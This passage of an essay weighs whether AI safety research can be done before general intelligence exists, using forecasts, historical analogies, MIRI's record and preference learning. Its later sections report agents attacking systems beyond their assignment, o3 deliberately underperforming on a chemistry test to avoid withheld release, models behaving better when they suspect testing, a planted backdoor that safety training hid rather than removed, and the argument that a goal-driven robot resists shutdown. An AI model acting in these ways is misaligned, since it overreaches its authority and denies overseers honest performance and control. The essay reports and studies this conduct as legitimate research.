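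A year later Newport was as sure as before. "We have no idea how to create such machines," he writes of superintelligence in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He adds that nobody knows whether they are possible, that many key innovations are missing, and that enlarging language models "won't be nearly enough". He is talking about machines too capable for people to control. General intelligence is a lower bar, so it may be much closer even if he is right.

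Many AI researchers had similar doubts about scaling in 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question did not specify a date, so the result doesn't show that three quarters of experts think AGI is far away, though critics often cite it that way. A researcher who thinks that present methods need one more good idea, and that someone will have it next year, would also have answered "unlikely". The companies were also changing how they train models and what tools they attach to them, so they weren't relying on scale alone. Nearly a quarter of the sample did not call success by scaling unlikely.

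### What systems could do by the autumn of 2026

One reader of Newport's later essay objected in the comments that the best models had scored under 2% on a test called ARC-AGI-3 early in 2026 and had "completely solved it" by September. This is nearly right, but the exact result matters because ARC-AGI-3 tests something that critics often say machines can't do. The player gets small, unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

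People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. On 3 September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The 62.7% is the score to compare with the 0.50% from March. The foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

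Even the lower score is evidence against the view that present methods had stalled at learning unfamiliar tasks. No new theory of intelligence appeared between March and September. But small games are much more orderly than a hospital or a building site, and the gap between the two harnesses shows that much of a score can depend on the software around the model.

Progress in mathematics was just as fast. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the research-level problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems in June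 2026. Faulty problems may have lowered the early score, but they can't explain such a large rise.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures something closer to work. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. That success rate is far below what an employer would expect of a dependable employee. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and finds that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026 it estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer, so the series can't show whether the trend continued after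 that.

Results on long research tasks are weaker. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. These are only two cases, but they bear on Deutsch's point more directly than any exam does, because the agents carried out the studies without producing findings that a specialist would accept.

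### Which general intelligence

Forecasts of general intelligence depend heavily on how it is defined. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a machine that outdoes the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a machine exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, had a median of 2047.

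In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the arrival of "weakly general AI" at August 2028 and the "first general AI system" at October 2032. The same community made both forecasts on the same evidence, so the four-year gap comes from the difference in definition. Neither the Metaculus forecasters nor the institute's experts have special knowledge of the answer, and the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

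Landgrebe and Smith's definition of general intelligence requires mastery of dialogue in full generality, which nobody knows how to build and perhaps nobody ever will. Deutsch's definition requires a machine to create new explanations, and there is little evidence that present training leads to this. OpenAI's charter requires only systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which a machine could do without ever having an original idea. The results of 2026 make it reasonable to think that some extension of present methods might meet that standard. This isn't certain, because work that takes months, or that nobody can score automatically, may require something that current training doesn't supply.

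The critics are right that there is no theory of intelligence and no blueprint for building it, but nobody has shown that there is no procedure for building it. Companies are using a procedure that has repeatedly produced abilities its critics didn't expect, and nobody knows its limits. For someone deciding whether to fund safety research, that is very different from having no idea how to begin.

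The definition of general intelligence also matters less for assessing the danger than for making forecasts. The agents in the attack on Hugging Face did not meet any agreed definition. Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, still thinks OpenAI's experiments before the attack were reckless, and he expects more "cyber mayhem" if the companies carry on as they are.

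## Whether a machine can be made safe before it is invented

Suppose the critics are right that nobody has even a procedure for building general intelligence. Their second premise is that nobody can then study how to make such a machine safe. They usually defend this with examples from older technologies. Those examples are worth checking, because people have tried to prepare for machines that didn't exist yet.

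### Bombs in the 1890s and jets in the 1920s

In *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, Bouchard imagines people in the 1890s who fear that a country will accidentally set off a bomb powerful enough to destroy a city, killing millions of its own citizens. They know no nuclear physics, so for all they can tell, the bomb might use gravity, ice, or energy from other dimensions. Someone who doesn't know what sets a bomb off can't design a mechanism to prevent accidents, or even say whether accidents are likely. Physicists knew far more by the late 1930s and the 1940s, and Bouchard thinks people's ability to reduce the risk had grown by a factor of millions.

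She chose her example well, because preventing an accidental explosion depends heavily on how the bomb works. Other precautions depend less on how the technology works. In 1899, four years before the Wright brothers flew, governments at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. The diplomats didn't need to know how an aeroplane works. Several great powers later declined to renew the ban, which is why it did nothing for the cities that air forces bombed.

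Yann LeCun makes a similar argument by comparing AI to aircraft. He told the BBC that people fear AI because they can't imagine how to make it safe, and compared them to someone in 1930 asking how to make a turbojet safe before it was invented, according to NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*. When a researcher leaving OpenAI in May 2024 called for urgent work on controlling machines much smarter than people, LeCun replied that people should first have some inkling of how to design a machine "smarter than a house cat", as Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reported. In the same reply, reprinted in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, he used the aircraft comparison again, this time with long-haul passenger jets in 1925.

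The jet comparison is less favourable to LeCun than it looks. Railway engineers had studied metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads, since the middle of the 19th century. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air because of fatigue in their pressurised cabins. Someone who studied cracks in 1925 was therefore doing useful work on jet safety without knowing what a turbojet was. But a funder in 1925 would have had no good way to single out that work from other engineering research, and the Comet's designers misjudged fatigue even though they knew about it.

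In an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun says that airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering. The editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in the course of this trial and error. The note describes the harm of learning from accidents, but it doesn't show that anyone could have learned the same things sooner.

In the same interview, though, LeCun says he has thought for years about how to make superintelligent machines safe. In the design he describes, engineers would hard-wire certain objectives into the system so that it couldn't produce any output that violated them while carrying out a task. He thinks writing these guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people. This is safety research on a machine that nobody has invented. LeCun may be right to reject the alarm, but he can't consistently claim that such research is impossible.

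A stronger version of the critics' argument is that anyone who understood a machine well enough to control it would understand it well enough to build it. Chatbots count against this view because companies build them without understanding them well. Zoos also count against it, since keepers can contain a tiger without being able to make one. But keepers need to know how high a tiger can jump, and nobody knows the equivalent for a general intelligence.

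### Preparing for machines built with known techniques

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered the second premise for a narrower case, in which developers reach general intelligence by enlarging and refining existing techniques, without any new idea about how intelligence works. He called such a machine "prosaic" AGI and put the chance that someone would build it at more than 10%. In that case researchers already know roughly what they have to make safe. They don't know details such as the exact layout of the network, but Christiano thought the existing alignment proposals hardly depended on those.

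He also put a limit on how much researchers could gain by waiting to learn the design. Suppose several designs are possible, each needs completely different safety work, and the likeliest has probability *p*. A dollar spent now on the likeliest design does its full good if the guess is right and none if it's wrong. On average it is worth *p* times as much as a dollar spent once the design is known, so

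value of a dollar after the design is known ÷ value of a dollar now ≤ 1/*p*

If *p* is 10%, knowing the design makes safety spending at most ten times as effective. Bouchard thinks safety spending might be millions of times more cost-effective in future. For the design alone to make that much difference, today's best guess would need less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right. That was surely true in the 1890s, when nobody would have listed a chain reaction in uranium as a candidate, but it is hard to believe of AI in 2026. Most of the researchers in the AAAI survey thought that scaling up present approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, but few of them can have meant that the chance was as low as one in a million.

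The limit applies only to the benefit of knowing which design is right. Later researchers would also have a real machine to experiment on, which Christiano thought might make them several times more productive, and they might have better theories.

Prosaic alignment is most useful if no big idea is missing, and LeCun thinks several are. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says "we need a few conceptual breakthroughs" before machines reach the kind of intelligence seen in people and animals. He favours a system that uses a world model to search for actions that reach a chosen goal. If he is right, research on why chatbots flatter their users may turn out to be a sidetrack. But LeCun has described his alternative in enough detail for others to study its safety. They can ask what such a machine would do if its model of the world were wrong about people, or if its goal left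 out something people care about. Safety research would have to wait only if the missing breakthrough were one that nobody can yet describe.

Researchers could also know a machine's design without knowing how to make it safe. Christiano admitted in 2016 that nobody could write code for the more ambitious alignment proposals, and some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. He answered that strong evidence of this would be very valuable, because people would then know they had to rely on agreements about what to build. That's true, but a failure to find a solution isn't yet evidence that none exists.

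### Faults in present systems

Other defenders of the research point to faults that AI systems already have. In 2026 AI agents repeatedly did things that nobody had authorised. In July about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills joined the attack on Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to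 release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Alignment researchers had long worried about this kind of fault, in which a system pursues a result by means its developers never intended, and they can now measure it. Britain's AI Security Institute ran simulated exercises on an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. A researcher can change how a model is trained, repeat the exercise and see whether the figure falls, while nobody in the 1890s could do anything like this with a bomb.

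Whether such research would help with a general intelligence depends on what causes the fault. One possible cause is that developers reward results but can't write down every rule they want a system to follow in getting them. In that case, any machine that people train or select for its results could have the same fault, whatever its design. But if the agents behave this way because of some quirk in how language models imitate human text, the fault may disappear if developers replace language models with something else. LeCun told TIME that language models are an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. He would presumably still want them to be safe, but a critic can fairly object to describing that safety work as research on superintelligence.

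Some of what went wrong was also ordinary carelessness. People had misconfigured Anthropic's tests, and a computer security specialist could prevent a repeat without any theory of alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic both employed safety researchers when the incidents happened. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that safety research works, although they do prove that there is something to study.

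### Claims about any capable agent

Some arguments are meant to hold for every sufficiently capable machine, whatever its design. For example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

LeCun rejects this argument. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, he says that evolution built the drive for control into people, and that engineers would have to be extremely careless to leave obvious safeguards out of a robot's objective. The argument he rejects does hold for an ideal agent that pursues one goal and plans far ahead, but determining whether real machines will be enough like that agent requires evidence about them.

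Mathematical results have the same trouble. In an essay for a competition run by Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program is safe to run. If such an algorithm existed, it could also be used to determine whether any program finishes. One could write a second program that runs the first and starts hurting people if the first finishes, then check whether the second is safe. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the safety checker can't exist.

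The proof is sound, and it covers machines that nobody has thought of yet. But as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a parallel proof shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, yet people still make reliable calculators. Engineers can build a program that they know how to check, so they don't have to check every possible program.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to do better with an argument about intelligence itself. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its deliberation before it deliberates. If someone had a simple method for predicting whether a highly intelligent machine would do harm, the machine could apply the method to itself and learn that result in advance, which contradicts the assumption. They conclude that no such method exists.

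The assumption is too strong for that conclusion. People often can't predict what they will decide to cook for their guests, but they can be very sure they won't decide to poison them. Similarly, a safety test only has to rule out harmful decisions, not predict every decision. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that a superintelligence's reasons for or against harming people may be much more complicated than a cook's, and they place the burden of proof on whoever says the machine is safe. If their argument succeeded, it would be a reason not to build such a machine at all, and waiting to see its design wouldn't help.

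### Why a long list of publications isn't enough

Yampolskiy offers a list of publications in answer to the claim that safety work can't be done today, but the list refutes that claim only if "work" means writing papers. The astronomer Percival Lowell published three books about Mars between 1895 and 1908, describing canals that turned out not to exist. A field can produce a large literature about something its members can't observe or have misunderstood, especially if reviewers share the same assumptions.

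Yampolskiy's survey also lists the objection that AI can't be made safe. People who raise it cite publications which show that parts of the problem, such as reliably containing a superintelligence, are impossible to solve. Counting papers as proof that the research is worthwhile would mean counting these too, even though the objectors cite them to show that it is a waste.

A useful paper lets someone do what they couldn't do before. It might help a developer detect or remove a fault, or help a government decide which experiments to forbid. Yampolskiy comes closer to this elsewhere in the same survey, when he says existing AI is already hazardous in some narrow areas, such as automated crime.

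### The atomic bomb from 1914 to 1940

Bouchard's example skips decades of the atomic bomb's real history. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel about a war with atomic bombs. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) notes that his bombs were small and burned indefinitely, making old battlefields uninhabitable. Wells had guessed the energy source but not how the weapon would behave. As Bouchard would expect, safety devices for Wells's bomb would have been useless on a real one.

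In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in *The Times* that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, had dismissed the idea of using atomic energy for practical purposes (Hargittai, 2023, *Leo Szilard*). Szilard thought of a way it might work, using the neutron, an uncharged particle that James Chadwick had discovered the year before. If a neutron hits an atom and the atom releases more than one neutron, those can hit further atoms, and the reaction grows. Szilard patented this chain reaction in 1934 and mentioned its potential for explosives. The British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but in 1936 the Admiralty agreed to.

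Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms on which the bomb depends, and parts of Szilard's patent were wrong, according to the Nuclear Museum. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a 72-page study of Szilard by Katja Grace. She couldn't establish whether he wanted the patent to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the military's attention, but she found it did neither.

After chemists in Berlin discovered fission in late 1938, Szilard knew exactly which results to keep secret. A bomb was possible only if each fission released enough neutrons, so he and a few colleagues urged other physicists not to publish measurements of how many were released. Many agreed, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on the subject. In Grace's account, its publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. She thinks Szilard's efforts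 probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much, because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. MIRI says these conclusions have not been separately vetted.

Szilard and Albert Einstein also wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, but Grace found no sign that this caused the American programme to speed up later. The letter is also an odd example of safety work, since the two men urged the United States to pursue the bomb before Germany did.

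Szilard's 1934 patent achieved nothing. By 1939 he had learned enough physics to run a campaign with a precise target, and critics of early work can fairly cite this as support. But in 1939 nobody had built a reactor, and the first bomb was six years away. Szilard had no design, though he knew which measurement other people would need to decide whether to start looking for one.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, warns against relying too heavily on a single case. He says the history of the atomic bomb may offer useful hints about AI, but not a detailed guide (Ord 2022).

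### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar decision in the early 1970s, when they had just found that an enzyme called EcoRI made it easy to join DNA from different organisms. Until then the hazards of mixing DNA had seemed remote because it was so hard to do, according to Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*. Some researchers now feared that putting new genes into laboratory bacteria could create a new disease, but nobody knew what would happen, according to Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025).

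A group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for an international moratorium. In February 1975 more than 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and drew up guidelines. They asked for stronger containment for experiments that seemed riskier, and recommended postponing the most dangerous ones. One form of containment used weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. This precaution works against many different dangers, so the biologists didn't need to know which one was real.

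No epidemic followed, though perhaps there would have been none without the guidelines either. Within a few years, the American government relaxed its version of them as experiments went ahead without accidents. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the meeting's legacy is the idea that scientists should regulate themselves, rather than any specific rule.

Asilomar is a poor example of making something safe before its invention. *Reconsidering Asilomar*, in The Scientist, dates the technique to 1973, and Grace, who also wrote a case study of the meeting, describes the technology as only a few years old and progressing quickly. The biologists already had the method and lacked only knowledge of what it would do. AI developers are in the same position if general intelligence grows out of present techniques. If it doesn't, a better comparison would be a meeting about DNA in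 1920, decades before the technique existed.

### Encryption against a computer nobody has built

Cryptography provides the clearest counterexample to the critics' second premise. Much of the encryption that protects bank payments and private messages is secure because ordinary computers can't factor very large numbers in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could. Nobody is known to have built one that large, but cryptographers have already developed methods that they expect to withstand one, and in 2024 the American standards agency NIST published the first three standards for such methods.

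They could do this because physicists had an exact theory of what a quantum computer can and can't do long before engineers could make a useful one. Anyone with a new encryption method could check it on paper against the known quantum algorithms and test whether existing computers could break it. In 2022, two researchers broke one such method in about an hour on an ordinary computer, while NIST was still considering it.

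Nobody can be certain that the new encryption methods will withstand a large quantum computer until one exists, and perhaps not even then. But they may already be doing some good, because if they hold, a spy who stores encrypted messages today will still be unable to read them in twenty years.

General intelligence is almost the opposite case. The cryptographers knew from theory what a quantum computer could do, though they had no machine. AI developers already have powerful machines but no theory of what the next one will be able to do. The cryptographers were also protecting everyone else from the quantum computer, rather than trying to make the computer itself safe. The nearest equivalent in AI risk work is securing hospitals and power grids against AI systems that can hack, which requires an estimate of what the attacking system will be able to do but no knowledge of how it will be built.

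### A search for other cases

The organisation AI Impacts looked for more examples of successful foresight. It had earlier listed features that some people say AI safety work has and successful precautions rarely have: the work begins at least fifteen years before the danger, the danger is unfamiliar and worries few respected scientists, the prediction is complicated, the remedy has little other use, and there is hardly any feedback on whether it works.

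AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) examined 20 leads in 10 to 20 hours and found no clear example of prescient action. Six cases might turn out to be examples on closer study, including quantum-safe encryption and early action against antibiotic resistance. None was as clearly prescient as Szilard's effort, which had modest success.

This is mildly bad news for anyone who funds early work. But the search was brief and, as AI Impacts had pointed out, a shortage of successes could mean either that such efforts usually fail or that people rarely make them. On the other hand, the known cases make foresight look better than it was, because people who prepared carefully for a danger that never came are easy to forget. In a comment on *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Carl Shulman notes that many historical examples are known because they were prescient or had an impact.

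AI safety research also no longer closely matches the cases AI Impacts was searching for. It matched them reasonably well in 2010, when few scientists were concerned and there was nothing to experiment on, but by 2026 many prominent AI researchers were worried and experiments gave results within days. The poor record in the survey is now evidence mainly about the more speculative part of the field, such as research on machines whose design nobody can guess.

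### What early work has to know

Szilard and the cryptographers had no blueprint of the machine they were worried about, but they knew something definite about the danger and could work out from it what to do. Szilard knew that the number of neutrons would decide whether a bomb was possible, and the cryptographers knew which mathematical problems a quantum computer could solve quickly. The people in Bouchard's example knew only that the explosion would be large.

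Quick feedback on whether a precaution works also helps. The cryptographers could attack their own methods, and the biologists could check whether their weakened bacteria died. Szilard had little such feedback, and he spent years on a patent that did nothing. Technical knowledge is also not enough. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report in which Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that Szilard and other scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb. Langosco doubts their strongest claim, that people can reliably affect such decisions only by making them themselves, but agrees that scientists who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with.

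In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) defends work on the future effects of AI if researchers are humble about what they know and tie their predictions to particular technology, keeping to "a clearly defined technological horizon". Research on how today's agents might behave with more skill and freedom meets the second condition, but research on superintelligence of an unknown kind doesn't unless it relies on a claim that holds for every design. Such claims tend to provide little information about any particular machine.

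Even research on a known design has to allow for the machine becoming more capable. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for aligning advanced machine learning systems, say that a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, or on the system being unable to think of some strategy. Funders can apply this standard to proposals today. For example, a safety test fails the standard if it works only while the model doesn't notice it is being tested, and models now notice more often than they used to.

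## What AI risk research has produced

The third premise of the waste argument is that research on making a general intelligence safe is useless. Researchers have worked on the problem for about twenty years, so we can check the premise against their results, but people disagree about what would count as a useful result.

The easiest standard to meet is new knowledge, which means finding something true that other researchers didn't know and can check. Adoption is harder, because a developer, a government or a testing institute has to do something differently as a result. The hardest standard anyone can apply today is a measured fall in dangerous behaviour. This means that a model lies, breaks rules or helps with weapons less often after someone applies a safety method, including in tests that played no part in its training.

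A method could meet all of these standards without lowering the risk of a catastrophe. There has never been an AI catastrophe, so nobody can compare how often they happen with and without the method. An experiment only measures how often one model misbehaves in one set of tests. To estimate the risk of catastrophe from that result, you would have to know how the model behaves outside tests, how closely later models will resemble it, and whether people will respond to its good behaviour by trusting it with more dangerous work.

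Critics are therefore right that no result so far proves the research has made a catastrophe less likely. But this doesn't establish the third premise, because research can still be useful if it produces other knowledge worth its cost.

### MIRI's attempt at a theory

The critics' best example is MIRI's mathematical work. The institute first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because its founders assumed a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. MIRI says it gave up that idea and turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on the abstract theory of intelligent agents.

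In a project summary for the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, MIRI's researchers compared their work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 derived the equation for a rocket's motion under ideal conditions, decades before anyone reached space. They knew they had no machine to study, but they hoped to find similar foundations for well-behaved AI. One aim was a better mathematical model of an agent that has no reason to resist when its programmers try to correct its goals.

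Another problem was whether a machine can trust its successor. Suppose a machine acts only after proving that the action is safe, and it is about to build an improved version that follows the same rule. It first has to show that whatever the new version proves safe really is safe. That would require proving that its own proof system never leads to a contradiction, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system above a certain strength can prove this about itself. The machine could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but the next successor would have to be weaker still.

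MIRI's best-known result, the method for pricing mathematical claims like bets, made some progress on such problems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) derives many of the method's properties from one rule about trading strategies. The prices come to reflect patterns that determine which claims are true, often long before anyone has the computing power to check the claims. A reasoner using the method also learns to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, without running into paradoxes like "this sentence is false".

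This is new knowledge, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and no developer is known to have used it to make a model safer.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reviewed five results from the previous eighteen months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Its reviewers included four technical advisers, seven professors and a graduate student. With one clear exception, they found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI's budget at the time was about $2 million a year. The advisers also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if developers built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), the approach AI companies have since taken.

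The review wasn't conclusive. MIRI had predicted that even if it had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. No outside academic reviewed logical induction, one of the five results, because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Open Philanthropy doubted its own verdict enough to grant MIRI $500,000 anyway. In 2017 it promised $3.75 million more over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*.

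That year MIRI started a more ambitious project to find a new way to build AI that people could align, without the kind of learning behind today's neural networks. Three years later its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject, or the underlying theory. MIRI had kept most of the work secret, partly to avoid helping anyone build a superintelligence sooner, so outsiders can't learn much from the failure.

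MIRI was more pessimistic in its January 2024 strategy update. It thought alignment research anywhere was "very unlikely" to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it made policy and public communication its main work. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. The five-year total was therefore between $29 million and $36 million, though not all of it paid for research. Some of the 2020 money, for example, went on relocating staff during the pandemic.

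Not everyone at MIRI sees its record this way. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said, as a personal opinion, that the early theory was a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. The employee also said that a large research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, was the right bet but produced "(essentially) nothing". Another commenter had asked how MIRI could tell which of its projects had succeeded and whether their goals were valuable. The employee's answer didn't include a measure a donor could check.

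Critics can fairly cite all this as evidence that able, well-funded people can spend years on AI safety and have little to show for it. But MIRI's own verdict doesn't fit the waste argument well. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, half of them expected artificial general intelligence within about nine years. They thought alignment research was too slow because they expected the technology soon, whereas the waste argument assumes that nobody knows how to build it. MIRI was also judging whether the field would solve the whole problem in time. A method that makes a chatbot lie half as often would hardly count by that standard, but it might be well worth its cost.

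MIRI is also a small part of the field. Its total spending in those five years was less than 4% of what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit in 2026.

### The grants of 2015

Few people have followed up on a whole batch of AI safety grants, so the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition is valuable evidence. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, awarded about $6.5 million to 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications, with money from Elon Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that the biggest risk was that the research might "simply turn out not to contribute usefully" to AI safety.

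The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that the recipients had organised or attended. These numbers mostly measure activity. Attending a workshop is barely a result, and peer reviewers weren't asked whether a paper would make AI safer.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is more informative. Open Philanthropy looked at the eight projects that would probably have gone unfunded without its money, and judged from their first-year reports that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Of all 37 projects, a programme officer thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He had little confidence in these judgements because he hadn't studied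 the projects in depth. He had also helped to run the competition.

The foundation ended up more worried about relabelling, in which researchers describe work they would have done anyway as AI safety. The four premises don't cover this kind of waste, in which the research may be good but the safety money changes nothing. The foundation also thought that eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who were somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects without the competition.

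These judgements came after a year and a half, though many of the projects ran for three years. Only a much later study could show what the $6.5 million achieved, and such a study would be hard to do well, because a grant's most important effect may be on what the researcher works on next. One grant went to Paul Christiano for research on how AI could learn what people value. Two years later he was the lead author of a paper that changed how companies train chatbots. He did that work at OpenAI with colleagues there and at DeepMind, so it would be rash to credit the grant.

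### Learning from human preferences

The 2017 paper dealt with tasks that are easy to recognise but hard to specify. It's difficult to write a formula that rewards a simulated robot for a backflip, but anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict these choices with the formula

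probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B = e^*R*(A) / (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B))

where *R* is the total reward that the model assigns to a clip. If clip A scores one point more than clip B, for example, the model predicts that a person will prefer A about 73% of the time. The robot then practised to get as much of this predicted reward as it could.

The simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers also found the method's main weakness. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

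OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In tasks where they had to stick to a given text, the trained models also made up facts 21% of the time instead of 41%. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with much the same method and released it that November. Its competitors adopted similar methods.

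So it is hard to call a technique from AI safety research useless when it produced new knowledge, spread to nearly the whole industry within a few years, and measurably reduced one kind of false answer. But making things up in a summary is a much smaller problem than causing a catastrophe. The hand in front of the camera suggests that the method may not be enough, because it trains a model to do what people approve of, and people can only judge what they can see and understand.

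### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions, which they defined roughly as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. In one test, a model reads in a document that its developers won't release it if it does too well on a chemistry exam. OpenAI's o3 sometimes responded by giving wrong answers on purpose.

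In a short set of principles, the researchers told the models not to act covertly and to report conflicts openly. They trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason about these principles before acting. In 26 tests that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold when the same models were given unfamiliar tests before and after training. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they did so more often after the training. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if they believed they were being tested and more often if they didn't. Some of the fall therefore came from the models recognising the tests, and nobody knows how much would remain in ordinary use. The researchers also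 found a few serious cases after the training.

In January 2024, Anthropic researchers described a model they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Several standard methods of safety training failed to remove this behaviour. One of them, in which people search for inputs that trigger the bad behaviour and train the model on them, seemed to teach the model to hide it better. The study shows that good test results don't rule out such faults, but it doesn't show that they arise naturally, because the researchers planted this one themselves.

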